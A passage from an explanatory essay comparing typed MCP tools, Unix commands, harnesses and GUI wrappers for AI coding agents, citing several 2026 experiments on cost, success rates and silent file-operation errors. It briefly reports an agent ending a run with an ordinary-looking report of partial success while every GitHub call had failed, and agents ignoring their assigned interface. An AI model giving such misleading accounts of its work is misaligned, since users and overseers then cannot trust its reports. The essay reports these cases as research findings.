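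In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents real tools and one job in a GitHub repository, which included creating a branch, changing a file and opening a request to merge the change. They tested seven harnesses and five models, and checked the repository instead of trusting the agent's report. Failures were equally common with MCP tools and ordinary commands.

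The harness had a larger and more stable effect on cost. Two minimal harnesses without MCP completed every run, and with ordinary commands they cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much as the other five. One small model completed the job in every harness, but its cost varied 139-fold between them. The test covered only one well-known kind of job, and it used `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which report more than `rm` or `mv` does. It therefore doesn't test the silent commands that cause most of the trouble described here.

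The experiment also produced a silent failure with typed tools. A mistake in one configuration file gave the MCP server the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The run's record contained no error, and the agent finished with an ordinary-looking report of partial success. Only its closing message mentioned the variable. If Alier Forment and colleagues had not found the mistake, they would have concluded that failed runs wasted over 40% of the money spent on MCP. The corrected figure was 12.9%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary commands.

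### What a redesign would cost

There is a good case for keeping the Unix tools. *Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents* praises them for having "narrow doors, large rooms". `wc`, for example, only counts, but it can count words, lines, characters or bytes. The essay contrasts this with badly designed AI tools that have vague names and do too many things unpredictably. A new set of tools for agents could easily be worse than the old commands, and models' training data would contain far fewer examples of it.

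Unix tools also combine well. To list a project's most active authors, an agent can run:

`git log --format=%an | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head`

This returns at most ten lines. With separate typed tools, the model might have to read thousands of names and count them itself, which would use more tokens and probably introduce errors. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless prefers typed tools for combining steps because text is fragile, and notes that an extra header line makes a later count wrong. For example, `docker ps | wc -l` prints 4 when three containers are running, because it counts the header. Typed tools avoid this mistake, but the data still passes through the model unless the harness can send one tool's result directly to another.

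Existing scripts are the largest obstacle to changing the tools. If `grep` returned zero even when it found nothing, a test such as `if grep -q error log.txt` would always succeed. `mv` also can't refuse a destination that doesn't exist, because people rename files by giving `mv` a name that doesn't exist yet.

Developers could let agents switch on new behaviour with an option on the command itself, which is safer than an environment variable because it affects only that command. Programs inherit environment variables from the shell, so if an agent sets one and then runs an old installation script, every `mv` in the script inherits it too.

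CLI Agent Spec's *Unix Naming Conventions for Agent-Facing CLIs* proposes a compromise for new tools. They would keep the names that models know and change the behaviour that causes trouble:

| Keep | Replace |
|---|---|
| Verbs such as `list`, `create` and `delete` | Silence after success |
| Long options such as `--dry-run` and `--recursive` | Short options whose meaning varies |
| Manual pages with examples | Questions that wait for an answer |
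| Exit codes 0, 1 and 2 | Non-zero codes for results that aren't errors |

This seems sensible but is hard to do consistently. The guide warns against short options, then recommends `-n` both for a dry run and for choosing a group of resources, and `-f` both for skipping confirmation and for following a log.

The exit codes are a more serious problem. The guide tells developers to reserve exit code 2 for bad arguments, because models have learned that meaning, but the project's own table uses 2 for a partial failure. A model that relied on its training would correct the arguments and rerun a half-finished job.

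### What happened when researchers wrapped whole applications

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, build command-line wrappers for programs that people normally control with a mouse, such as image editors and office software. Each wrapper keeps the original program but gives the agent named commands, a saved project state, an undo history, results in JSON and usually a dry run. The wrapper for the image editor GIMP runs the real program and raises an error if the expected picture doesn't appear on disk, even if the exit status is zero.

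This addresses most of the complaints in earlier sections without giving up the command line. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such wrappers work. They gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Some agents used the graphical interface (GUI) through screenshots, clicks and typing. The others had to make their changes through CLI-Anything's commands and couldn't edit the files directly. Both groups had the same goals, starting files and final checks.

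| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best GUI agent (GPT-5.4) | 59.1% |
| Best command-line agent (GPT-5.5) | 48.2% |
| The same command-line agent with repaired commands | 69.3% |

The top two rows use different models. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% with the commands, so the gap was larger when the model was the same. These results contradict the claim in *Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents* that agents using a GUI are "miles behind", at least for desktop applications with these commands.

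Most failures came from missing or faulty commands. The original wrappers could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, Zhou and colleagues attributed 93.8% to operations that the wrapper lacked or didn't perform as documented. In one task, an agent had to add chapter labels to a recording, but the available commands didn't reliably save them in the project file.

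The 69.3% is an upper bound, because the researchers used the final checks to decide what to repair. Even then, the success rate fell slightly for documents and spreadsheets and didn't change for web tasks. The researchers also barred agents from writing their own code or editing files directly, which a real agent in a shell would often do. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent loses when a new interface that covers only part of the job replaces a flexible one, not how Unix compares with a GUI.

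### Four places to make the change

The options differ in who has to do the work and in what they leave out:

| What changes | Who must act | What could break | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | The maintainers of each program | Old scripts, if the default changes | Programs nobody updates and old versions already installed |
| The harness | The makers of each harness | Little, though the model gets longer results and some false alarms | What the user really wanted, and effects on other computers |
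| The shell, replaced by typed tools | Whoever writes a tool for each operation | Pipes and existing scripts | Every operation without a tool |
| The model | The companies that train models | Nothing on the user's computer | Facts that the model doesn't look up |

If the `archive` folder doesn't exist, `mv april.csv archive` renames the file to `archive`. The Linux version of `mv` already has a `-t` option that makes the command fail in this case, but the agent has to use it. A harness could leave `mv` unchanged and report to the model that `april.csv` is now called `archive`. A typed tool could have a `destination_folder` field and return an error if the folder is missing. A well-trained model would first run `test -d archive` to check that the folder exists.

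The harness seems the best place to start, because a few companies could help most users by changing it, without breaking anyone's scripts. Yang and colleagues designed RECEIPT to wrap each command without changing the program or the agent. YoloFS connects to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI through a hook, which is a point where a harness lets other software intervene before each command. The hook is easy to copy, but the file system underneath is harder because it needs its own component in the Linux kernel.

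A harness can report that a folder has disappeared, but it often can't determine whether the user wanted that. The agent misjudged what the user wanted in three of the YoloFS tasks.

Typed tools work best for a few common and risky operations, such as moving, deleting and overwriting files. Zhong and colleagues note that harnesses already have built-in tools for reading, editing and searching, and that agents use the shell for everything else. Without the shell, an agent couldn't run most programs until somebody wrote a tool for each. If the shell stays, the agent may keep typing `mv` out of habit instead of using the typed tool. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents often ignored their assigned interface.

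Users can also tell the model to check its work, as Xu and colleagues did successfully in their calendar experiment. This is easy, but less reliable in long sessions. In 56 of the 290 reports on file misuse, the agent didn't follow an instruction. In 28 of these, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long conversation, so no model could have followed it. Training the model to check its work would avoid this problem, but users would have to wait for a new version.

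The unplugged backup disk from the first section is harder to catch than any of these cases. A harness that lists changed files would report a new archive in `/mnt/backup`, as the user expects, and a general archiving tool would report success. Catching the error requires knowing that this folder should be a separate disk and checking that it is connected. A special backup tool could do this, or the model could be trained to run `mountpoint` before relying on the backup.
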